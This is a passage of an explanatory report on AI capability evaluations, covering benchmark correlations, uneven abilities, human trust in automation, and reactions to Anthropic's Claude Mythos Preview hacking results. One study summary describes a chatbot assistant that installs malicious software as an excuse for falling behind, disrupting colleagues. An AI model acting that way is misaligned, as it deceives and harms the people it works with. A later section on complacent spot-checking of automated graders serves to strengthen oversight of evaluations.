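To calculate a correlation, a statistician first converts each score into its distance from that test's average, measured in units of the test's standard deviation (its typical spread). On task A the average is 80% and the standard deviation is about 8.2 points, so the three models become −1.22, 0 and +1.22. On task B the average is 10% and the standard deviation is about 4.1 points, and the models again become −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The correlation is the average product of these pairs:

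(1.5 + 0 + 1.5) / 3 = 1

The first step removes the averages, which also removes all information about how hard each task is. Scores of 75%, 80% and 85% on task B would give the same answer.

Scores on real benchmarks can also be correlated but far apart. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a US history test and GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic problems, had a correlation of 0.67, but the median score was 79% on the history test and 9% on the arithmetic. Part of that gap comes from the format, since guessing would get about a quarter of the four-option history questions right, while the arithmetic problems had no options. (These were mostly small models from before March 2024, and current models solve such problems easily.) A reader who knew only the history score and the correlation could not have predicted the 9%.

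Predicting a level also requires other models' scores on both tasks. In the invented example, the score on task B is always 30 points below half the score on task A, so a fourth model that scores 86% on task A should score about 13% on task B. Zhu's predictions used formulas derived in this way from other models already tested on the hidden benchmark.

Even then, the prediction is reliable only within the range of the models already tested. The same formula gives an impossible score of −5% on task B for a model that scores 50% on task A. It gives 20% for a model that gets everything right on task A, and the same for any better model, because that model would also score 100% on task A. New frontier models, which evaluators most need to make predictions about, are often at or beyond the top of the range.

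### Models from different years

Mixing old and new models in the data also inflates correlations between task scores. Suppose one old model scores 20% on task A and 30% on task B, and another scores 30% on A and 20% on B. One new model scores 80% on A and 90% on B, and another scores 90% on A and 80% on B. Within each generation, the model that is better at one task is worse at the other, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models, it is +0.95, because the new models beat the old ones at both tasks.

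Epoch AI acknowledges this limitation in its own figures. One of the benchmarks it uses, METR's Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Researchers have tried to measure the effect of release date by subtracting the part of each score that it predicts. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), this lowered the average correlation among five benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71 across 19 models. After Zhu's adjustment, the general factor accounted for 59.6% of the variation the benchmarks share, down from 74.5%, but the uncertainty was so large that the true reduction could be zero.

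Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. According to Zhu's summary, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once Kearns removed the effect of size. On the bell-curve assumption, a correlation of 0.48 means that the better of two models on one test is also better on another about two times in three.

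Newer and larger models really are better at many things, and adjusting for date or size removes that improvement along with any distortion, so the adjusted figures aren't simply the true ones. Someone who wants to know whether this year's model will beat one from three years ago should use the unadjusted correlation. The adjusted one is needed for choosing between two models released in the same month, and Zhu recommends comparing models within a single release window for this reason.

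### Why abilities go together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and improve together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

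The difference matters a lot for tasks that nobody has tested. In a deep world, a model that gets better at coding and chemistry homework should also get better at planning a chemical attack, even though no developer wants that. In a contingent world, a dangerous skill could lag far behind the model's benchmark scores unless it relies on something developers train for, as hacking relies on coding. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence. Neither is conclusive, since specialised training could also generalise well.

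If developers increasingly specialise, the general factor should weaken, and Krakauer reports that it has. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and for 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length arrived. But the second figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. By then the best models were also close to full marks on some of these tests, which left little variation to correlate. Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 still has one dominant factor, so it is too early to conclude that the general factor has weakened.

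Krakauer's second argument for specialisation is weaker than it appears. After he subtracted the general factor from the scores on five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 correlations between the benchmarks were negative, as if strength in one area came at the expense of another. But all five benchmarks counted about equally towards the factor, so subtracting it is close to subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, which by itself produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to Krakauer's −0.24.

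The pattern of those correlations is more informative than their sign, because it also appeared when Krakauer removed only the time trend. GSM8K then correlated at 0.90 with a test of writing short programs and at 0.47 with a test of graduate-level science. Few people would have guessed from the subject matter that scores on arithmetic problems would correlate so strongly with scores on programming.

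### Evidence of jaggedness

The best-known early evidence that AI abilities are uneven comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) recounts that AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. Dell'Acqua's team called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier". That boundary has moved a long way since 2023, so the experiment doesn't show which tasks current models will fail.

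Gans, an economist, models mathematically why users run into more failures than an average suggests. He compares an AI to a bridge. The pylons are questions the AI can answer correctly, and the planks between them are its interpolations, which sag more over longer spans. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long ones. Weighted by distance walked, the average span is therefore (0.2 × 2) + (0.8 × 8) = 6.8 metres, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox.

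In the full version, the known questions lie at random along a line, with an average of λ of them per unit of length. The correct answer drifts unpredictably from one to the next, and the AI draws a straight line between the answers it knows. For a question at distance *a* from the nearest known question on one side and *b* from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is

*a* × *b* / (*a* + *b*)

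The error is zero at a known question and largest halfway between two of them. Its average within a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length. The average gap has length 1/λ, but a randomly chosen question is more likely to fall in a long gap, so the gap it falls in has an average length of 2/λ. Users therefore encounter, on average, twice the error calculated by weighting every gap equally. Doubling λ, which is how Gans represents a larger AI, halves both figures and keeps their ratio at two, so the AI gets better but stays just as uneven.

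Both conclusions rest on assumptions that may not hold. The doubling applies only to a benchmark that gives short and long gaps equal weight. A benchmark made from a fair sample of users' questions would show the right error rate. The finding of constant unevenness depends on new knowledge arriving at random, but a developer who looked for the worst gaps and filled them first would make the AI more even. Gans's more durable point is that users can't tell from an average, even an accurate one, which of their own questions fall in a gap.

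Researchers at Google measured some of these gaps in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly. Under a stricter measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on all four tries. The same five models passed between 80.5% and 92.4% of the families, with an average of 85.8%.

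The drop is smaller than it would be if mistakes were scattered at random. Passing a family takes 16 correct answers, so a model that was right 97% of the time would then pass only 61% of families (0.97 multiplied by itself 16 times). The five models did much better, so their mistakes must have clustered in a minority of families. How reliably a model answers one question in a family is therefore probably a good guide to how reliably it will answer close variants.

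Those five models also solved every family when the team counted the best of four tries, so they could do the tasks they had failed, but not reliably. That unreliability matters less to an attacker who can check whether an exploit works, because the attacker can keep trying until one does. It matters more to a company that leaves a model to work unattended and needs it to be right every time. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that small error rates add up over many steps. If errors were independent, a model that got each step right 97% of the time would probably make at least one mistake in a 23-step job.

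The exam can't be used to estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the team started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong and kept only those where a failure would look absurd. The results are better evidence about which kinds of easy question models get wrong. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. Models were therefore roughly twice as likely to get a question wrong if it included an image. Extra reasoning also helped much less with images than with text.

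The difference between text and image tests explains much of the apparent conflict between the jaggedness and the general factor. The strongest evidence that abilities go together comes almost entirely from text. Ilić and Gignac had no spatial tests, and Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had been tested on it. Much of the clearest evidence that a model can be strong in one ability and weak in another, including Claude Fable 5's failures on the rope puzzles, comes from images.

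### What to infer from a narrow result

A narrow result is reasonable evidence of how a model ranks against others. If a model beats its contemporaries on one text benchmark, it will probably beat most of them on another, though the correlations above imply that its chance of beating any one rival is only about two in three to four in five. Those odds apply to the kinds of test that researchers have already compared, and are little help in predicting results on a task unlike any of them.

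It is also reasonable to expect similar results on close variants of the same task, where the kind of input and answer stay the same. A shared subject alone does not justify that expectation. The lowest correlation in Ilić and Gignac's data, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions from the same test battery, partly because many of the models did little better than guessing on both.

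Other inferences need their own evidence. An evaluator who wants to know a model's success rate on a different task should measure it directly or estimate it from the results of several models on both tasks. Reliability has to be measured over repeated tries. A change of format, such as from text to images or from answering questions to carrying out a task, also calls for a new test. The same is true after a failure, since a model that miscounts coffee mugs may still give expert advice in writing.

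Suppose a new model correctly answers 80% of a set of written virology questions, and a model released a month earlier answers 70%. An evaluator can reasonably write that the new model is probably better at other written biology questions too. She can't conclude that it would spot 80% of the mistakes in photographs of a laboratory experiment, or even that it would spot more of them than the older model. If ten earlier models have taken both tests, she can use their scores to make a rough estimate, provided the new model's 80% is within the range of their written scores. If it is higher than any of those, she should run the photograph test before giving a figure.

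## How trust in machines grows, collapses and spreads

Psychologists studied how people judge machines long before chatbots existed. Most of this research concerns operators, such as pilots and plant controllers, who work alongside an automated system and must decide how closely to check it. It covers how their attention changes after the system has worked well for a while, and how far distrust spreads after it fails. Readers of a capability report aren't operators, so some of these findings apply to them better than others.

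### Complacency

Complacency is reduced checking of a machine that has so far appeared reliable. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulator on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any malfunction the routine missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either low or high, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse than the others at noticing its failures.

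The constant condition included routines that were consistently poor, so a consistent machine may make its users complacent even if it isn't very good. The effect also depended on workload. When participants only had to monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

Paying less attention to a reliable machine is partly sensible, because checking takes time away from other work. But the loss of checking can outweigh the gain in reliability. In an invented example, an old system makes errors in 10% of cases and its user catches 90% of those errors, so 1% of cases go wrong unnoticed. A new system makes errors in only 2% of cases, but its reassured user catches only 30% of those errors. Now 1.4% of cases (0.02 × 0.70) go wrong unnoticed, although the new system makes a fifth as many errors.

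A closely related problem is automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, defines as over-relying on an automated system, sometimes even when other information contradicts it. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. They also found that simple practice did not cure complacency, and that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

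People can show automation bias and still benefit greatly from a machine's help. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments in MRI scans. AI help raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. The error rate therefore fell by 9.2 percentage points, and automation bias accounted for less than 2 points of the errors that remained.

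People also differ in how much they trust a machine before they have seen it do anything. Biswas and colleagues ran an experiment with three tasks and one AI assistant, and measured participants' general trust in automation on a five-point scale. For each extra point of trust, participants' starting estimate of the AI's accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher. Participants who scored higher on AI literacy also started with higher estimates. Two officials can therefore open the same report with very different expectations, and knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily make a reader more sceptical.

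### Why one error can do so much damage

People's trust in a machine changes more when it fails than when it succeeds. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a system with an automated aid that identified faults. They varied how long the aid worked properly before it failed, and whether the failure was the first or second the participant had seen. Failures changed both trust and complacency more than correct recommendations did.

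A mistake also tends to hurt a machine's reputation more than a person's. The best-known evidence comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), as summarised in *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023). People who knew nothing about how well an algorithm or a human adviser performed had no preference between them. After seeing their adviser make a mistake, whether algorithm or human, they cut their reliance on the algorithm more than on the human. Researchers call this reluctance to rely on algorithms "algorithm aversion". *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that it occurs even when people know the algorithm is more accurate and lose money by ignoring it.

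Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2002. They explain that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so its errors stand out. This fits the trivia experiment described earlier, in which people who had seen no results expected an AI to beat them by 3 questions out of 12.

If people start with such high expectations, a sharp loss of trust can be reasonable. Suppose an observer thinks a machine is 80% likely to be nearly perfect (right 99.9% of the time) and 20% likely to be merely good (right 90% of the time), so she expects it to be right 97.9% of the time. After one error, the chance that it is nearly perfect falls to about 4%, and her estimate of its accuracy falls to 90.4%.

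She also knows a human adviser, who she thinks is equally likely to be right 95% or 85% of the time, so she expects 90% accuracy. One error lowers that to 87.5%. Her estimate for the machine has fallen by 7.5 points and her estimate for the human by only 2.5, as Bayes' rule requires, but the machine is still the better choice, so switching to the human would be a mistake.

The type of error also matters. In target-detection experiments, people trusted an automated aid less after it made errors on targets they could easily spot. Human projection would explain this, because people who assume that what is easy for them is also easy for the aid will take such a miss as a sign of general incompetence.

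Other experiments have found the opposite of aversion, which researchers call "algorithm appreciation". Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people making numerical estimates gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. The most likely reason for the difference is that the people in these experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas aversion is strongest in people who have.

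Trust in algorithms also depends on the task. Longoni and colleagues report that people prefer algorithms when they want objectivity, and avoid them for tasks that are subjective or seem unique to each person. They also cite an experiment by Berger and colleagues in which an error did not cause the extra loss of reliance if the algorithm could learn. This suggests that people's beliefs about an algorithm's performance matter more than a general dislike of machines. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* also cites evidence that people's willingness to rely on an algorithm depends more on how well they think it works than on their unease about it.

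A reader who sees only a model's headline score is in much the same position as Logg's participants. A reader who sees a transcript of the same model making a blunder is closer to Dietvorst's participants, and may think much less of the model as a result.

### When one part fails

Many machines have several automated parts. Users with component-specific trust judge each part separately, and users with system-wide trust judge them all together.

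*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes studies from the 1990s in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which failed occasionally. Participants could lose trust in that subsystem without losing trust in the other two.

Later experiments mostly found system-wide trust. In Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, 36 people did a tracking task that simulated a drone flight while they monitored two gauges, each with its own automated aid. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition, according to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016). An unreliable aid on one gauge reduced people's trust in a reliable aid on the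 other.

Some generalising was understandable with two gauges, because the bad aid was half the system. But distrust also spread when Rice and Geels used four gauges, and when Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight, with a single aid that was only 70% reliable. With eight gauges, distrust spread more when the faulty aid raised false alarms than when it missed real problems.

Rice and colleagues then tested whether people need to experience the failure themselves. They asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight. About half imagined that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot blamed the automation, while the rest imagined an uneventful flight. Those who imagined the failure had less trust in the masks and also in other devices, such as the autopilot and the landing gear. In a second study, 120 people imagined a trip in a rental car, and about half imagined that the low-fuel light came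 on when the tank was almost full. Again, the imagined fault lowered trust in the other devices as well as the faulty one.

Some of that spread seems reasonable, since a faulty oxygen mask is some evidence, though weak, that the airline maintains its planes badly. Rice and colleagues also looked for characteristics that would predict who generalised most. The only one they found was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail, which explained about a fifth of the variation. They conclude that the effect occurs regardless of age, income and other traits. That conclusion is too strong, because the first analysis tested 12 predictors on only about 50 people and could easily have missed a modest effect.

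Attempts to keep distrust from spreading have had mixed results. Lopez and colleagues recount that Walliser, de Visser and Shaw gave people separate feedback on each component, which helped them tell the components apart but did not stop distrust from spreading. Kluck and colleagues gave people four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, and distrust still spread.

Lopez and colleagues had more success with distinct voices. They gave 82 students a simulated smart home in which automated assistants adjusted the lights in four rooms. The automation always worked in the first half of the experiment, but in the second half it worked only 60% of the time in one room. Participants who had a single voice assistant for the whole house changed their trust in it for every room. Those who had four assistants with different names and voices lost trust only in the faulty one.

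Both groups reduced their use of the automation only in the room where it was failing, even though the single-voice group said that its trust had changed for the whole house. These participants got feedback on the lights after every trial, so they could easily see which parts worked. A reader without such feedback may have to act on the general impression.

### From one system to others

Distrust can also spread between separate systems. Longoni and colleagues ran 13 studies, with 3,724 participants in total, on how people react to learning that a government algorithm has failed. In the first study, participants read a news article, based on a real case, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly care was cut from 56 hours to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm was to blame, and half that a person was. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing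 the same job in Kentucky was to make a mistake.

The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Longoni and colleagues found gaps of almost the same size in a nationally representative sample of 300 people and among 202 people who worked or had trained in computing and technology. The effect is consistent but modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant who read about an algorithm would give a higher rating than one who read about a person about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

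Longoni and colleagues attribute it to a belief that algorithms are much alike. In another study, 502 participants rated how similar the algorithms (or people) doing such jobs were to each other. The average rating was 5.60 out of 7 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. This difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in predicted failures. Participants' scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms made no difference to how much they generalised.

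The first three studies can't show on their own that distrust had spread, because no group rated the second algorithm without first reading about a failure. Participants might have had a lower opinion of algorithms from the start. In a later experiment, Longoni and colleagues described the failed algorithm as one of a varied group with little in common, and the difference between algorithms and people disappeared. This makes the alternative explanation less likely, because participants who already distrusted algorithms, or held them to a higher standard, should still have expected the second one to fail.

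Those participants only read about failures. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and colleagues in which people used several algorithms for tasks such as forecasting. When one algorithm performed badly, people became less willing to use other, unrelated ones, a "one bad apple" effect. Richardson and colleagues think this happens because a bad experience weakens people's belief in what humans and AI can achieve together.

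Moral judgements spread in a similar way. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), about 720 people read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other, it installed ordinary software by the usual procedure.

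Participants then rated how prone such assistants in general were to immoral acts, on a scale from 1 to 7. For chatbots, the average was 2.74 after the ordinary story and 3.93 after the malicious one. For human assistants, it rose from 2.67 to 3.49. The rise was somewhat larger for chatbots, but not by a statistically significant amount.

In a second experiment, with 684 people, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general instead of assistants. This time, the malicious AI lowered people's opinion of all AIs, but the malicious human didn't lower their opinion of all humans. The researchers call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as outsiders who are all alike.

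The double standard could also arise because people know more about humans than about AIs. Adults have met thousands of humans, so a story about one more should hardly change their view of humanity. In the earlier example using Biswas and colleagues' formula, one wrong answer lowered a 70% belief based on nine observations by 7 points. With 1,000 observations, the drop would have been only 0.07 points. If this explanation is right, the double standard should fade as people gain experience with AI, though experience may not help so much if the cause is that people see AIs as outsiders.

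Treating AI systems as alike is sometimes reasonable. Two language models from the same developer may well share a flaw, so a failure in one is a good reason to check the other. But Longoni and colleagues point out that government algorithms come from many different contractors and in-house teams, so one agency's failure is weak evidence about another's system.

Most of these experiments tested only how distrust spreads. There is less evidence about trust, but the Biswas experiment suggests that it spreads too, at least when one system does several tasks. Participants carried their confidence in the AI from one task to the next. After accounting for their confidence at the end of a task, Biswas and colleagues found that the AI's actual accuracy on that task made no further difference to what participants expected on the next.

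### Complacency about automated graders

Dangerous-capability evaluations can produce thousands of answers, so evaluators often use an automated grader, which may be a language model, to mark them. An evaluator who supervises a grader is an operator, so the research on complacency applies directly to her. She has other work to do and the grader's marks have usually matched hers, so she may spot-check it less and less. If the grader then starts marking dangerous answers as harmless, the report will understate what the model can do.

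She can protect herself by deciding in advance how many randomly chosen answers to check and not reducing that number when the grader does well. Suppose the grader marks 5% of answers wrongly. If she checks 20, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If she checks 60, it is 95%.

This assumes that she notices every error in front of her, and complacency makes that doubtful. A colleague can measure her attention by planting errors among the answers she checks. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, she is noticing about 60%. So if she also finds three real errors, the sample probably contains about five. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

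Planted errors may also keep the reviewer alert, since people in the flight simulator noticed more failures when the automation's reliability varied. This is an extrapolation, because planting errors makes the reviewer see mistakes more often without changing the grader's reliability.

### From operators to readers

Suppose a report warns that a model can find serious software flaws, and a journalist illustrates the story with a picture puzzle the model got absurdly wrong. Readers may conclude that such a foolish system can't be dangerous. Some direct evidence supports this worry, because Longoni's participants were readers rather than operators, as were the parents who lost confidence in a chatbot after reading its odd mistakes. But those studies measured whether people expected more failures or would use the system, not whether an absurd failure makes people dismiss a warning about a different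 ability.

Distrust also has different consequences for operators and readers. An operator who distrusts a machine checks it more or stops using it, which wastes effort but is often safe because it keeps the operator from relying on a bad machine. A reader who thinks a model is incompetent may see less need for precautions against it, and could be unprepared if the model is dangerous.

Readers also form an opinion of the evaluators. If a warning turns out to be a false alarm, readers may take the next one less seriously, even if it comes from a different organisation. The gauge experiments give this some support, since distrust spread further after false alarms than after misses. But automated gauges are very different from organisations that publish reports, and no experiment described here tested whether distrust spreads between such organisations.

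The opposite risk is that a run of reassuring reports weakens scrutiny of the next one. This is the largest extrapolation, because people in the flight simulator became complacent within half an hour, while readers may wait months between reports. If the effect carries over, it should be strongest in officials who read the reports alongside many other duties and weakest in reviewers who have no other duties.

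Some of that confidence would be justified, since several sound reports are evidence that a developer tests carefully. But they are much weaker evidence that its next model is safe. If five models in a row could not help a novice make a weapon, and the sixth is considerably more capable, the sixth needs as much scrutiny as the first.

Evaluators may be able to limit how far readers generalise from a failure. In one of Longoni's experiments, describing algorithms as varied removed the extra spread. This is the most relevant evidence because the description was only a few sentences long, and a report can easily include that. For example, an evaluator who finds that one model miscounts objects in photographs could add that another developer's model, trained differently, passed the same test. She should say so only if it is true, and if the two models share a weakness, she should report that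 too.

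## How publics and experts reacted to published AI results

The experiments described so far showed participants results chosen by researchers, but readers of a real capability report also see the developer's announcement and the press coverage, and already have opinions about the company. A well-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and withheld from the public, mainly because of its hacking ability. Within two weeks, some readers had concluded that almost no computer was safe, while others had dismissed the announcement as marketing.

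### What Anthropic claimed

To break into software, an attacker has to find a vulnerability, which is a flaw that can be used to attack it, and then develop an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), stated that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at both tasks. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model only to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar.

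*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. It also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

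Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the conditions of the Firefox test. Anthropic ran it without the browser's sandbox, which confines the code a web page runs, and without some other defences. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 successes do not represent 181 different ways into Firefox. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Overall, Mythos Preview used four flaws and Opus 4.6 used one.

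Outsiders couldn't check the claim of "thousands" of vulnerabilities because more than 99% of them had no fix yet, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Human contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from those reports to the rest. They also published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased findings, which would let anyone confirm later that Anthropic had them in April.

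### What the UK institute found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the main independent evidence of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

Each puzzle tests a skill in isolation, so AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

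AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also began with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not tell whether well-defended ones were at risk. The model failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial site. AISI expected better results with a larger computing budget because the model was still improving when it reached the limit.

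Ten attempts don't measure a success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate is 30%, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five independent attempts would succeed. That calculation fits the simulation better than a real attack, where the first failed attempt might alert someone.

Commentators interpreted AISI's findings in opposite ways. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, wrote that they supported Anthropic's claim that the model was exceptionally good at identifying vulnerabilities. This goes a little too far, because AISI tested finding flaws together with exploiting them and did not test the model on the heavily checked software that Anthropic's claim was about. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, called the findings "perhaps a useful reality check" and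 stressed that the model "only" finished the simulation 3 times in 10. The word "only" is odd here, because no model had completed the simulation before.

### Alarm

US officials acted before AISI had published anything. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting on the day of the announcement. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting that week, and the Bank of England was planning one.

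The officials may have called urgent meetings without overreading the evidence. They only had to think the chance that Mythos Preview could break into any bank was high enough to justify a few hours of the executives' time. Anthropic had also been briefing the government, so the officials may have known more than the public did.

Some columnists went well beyond the evidence. In *Wipe out a 'civilization'?*, a Los Angeles Times column, Chabria wrote that the model could hack into almost any computer system, "no matter how secure", within days or hours. Her example was a teenager who breaks into a school district's system to change a grade and accidentally destroys California's power grid. Thomas Friedman's New York Times column, which The San Juan Daily Star reprinted as *Anthropic’s restraint is a terrifying warning sign* (2026), said that if the model became widely available, every criminal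 and terrorist organisation could hack any major infrastructure system.

The closest Anthropic came to describing someone like Chabria's teenager was its account of the engineers who had a working exploit by morning. But they were professional engineers at an AI company, and an exploit for one program is not enough to control a power grid. An attacker would still have to get into the right network, avoid detection and know how the equipment works, and AISI's simulation left out most of those obstacles.

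Chabria also quoted the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who expected the same to happen with synthetic biology and chemical weapons. He may turn out to be right, but Anthropic's tests did not show this for Mythos Preview. The system card describes the model as more capable than earlier ones but "effectively similar" in its overall risk of helping anyone make known types of chemical or biological weapons.

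In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi quotes the critic Gary Marcus as writing that the model was not "even better at biology than the last model" and was therefore tuned to particular tasks. But a similar level of biological risk doesn't mean the model didn't improve at biology. Carlini and colleagues also state that Anthropic did not train the model specifically for hacking, and that its hacking skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

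Other readers thought Mythos Preview showed that AI progress in general was speeding up. *Over eight months of progress in two* took its title from a chart of Anthropic's capability index, on which the model scored about 8 points above one released two months earlier. The chart covered only Anthropic's models, so part of the jump could have been Anthropic catching up with its competitors. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from early May, also included other companies' models and put Mythos Preview only one or two months ahead of the general trend.

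### Dismissal

In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus argued that Anthropic had made its test too easy by turning off the sandbox, that freely available models could already do much of the same work, and that the model was only an incremental improvement. He wrote, "to a certain degree, I feel that we were played".

He was right about the sandbox in the Firefox test, so that test can't show that the model could attack an ordinary user's browser. But Carlini and colleagues also describe a separate browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped two layers of sandbox. One success doesn't show how often the model could do this, but it shows that the model didn't always need the defences turned off.

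In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport made the fullest case that progress was gradual. He pointed out that GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities in a 2024 experiment, and that Opus 4.6 had already found over 500 previously unknown ones. This usefully corrected readers who thought the ability was new. But these earlier results are not evidence of how large the latest improvement was, since a skill can exist for years and then improve suddenly.

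To judge how much Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6, Newport compared their scores on CyberGym, a benchmark in which the model is given a description of a known flaw and must write an input that triggers it. Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, a gain he called "solid incremental progress". But the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. The benchmark was also a poor choice for his argument, because it doesn't require the model to find an unknown flaw or build a complete exploit, the abilities Anthropic had emphasised.

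Newport and Marcus both relied heavily on an experiment by the security company AISLE. Its researchers gave the relevant code for vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models that anyone can download. The models recognised many of the same problems. Newport cited the experiment as two separate findings, one from the chief executive of Hugging Face and one from AISLE's Stanislav Fort. A reader commented below his essay that the chief executive was just quoting Fort.

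The same reader quoted AISLE's caveat that its results were an upper bound on what the models could find alone, because it had shown each model the faulty section of code directly, often with a hint about what to look for. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections, one of which contains a serious flaw. A small model might recognise the flaw 95% of the time when shown that section, but also wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones. If it scanned the whole program, it would raise about 500 false alarms, which someone would have to check to find the real flaw. A model that could test the flagged sections by trying to build a working exploit would save most of that effort.

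AISLE replies in the same passage that well-designed software around a model would narrow the model's search. That may be true, but the experiment didn't test it. The result supports the claim that small models can recognise some serious flaws once something else has found where to look.

### The defenders' replies

*How scary is Claude Mythos?*, an explainer from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, described the model as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". Its presenter, Wiblin, later answered critics in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, which defended the general alarm but withdrew that sentence. He explained that he had based the claim on the model's reported ability to find serious flaws in all the main browsers and operating systems. But finding flaws doesn't guarantee that an attacker can combine enough of them to get in, and some devices, such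 as iPhones, are especially hard to attack.

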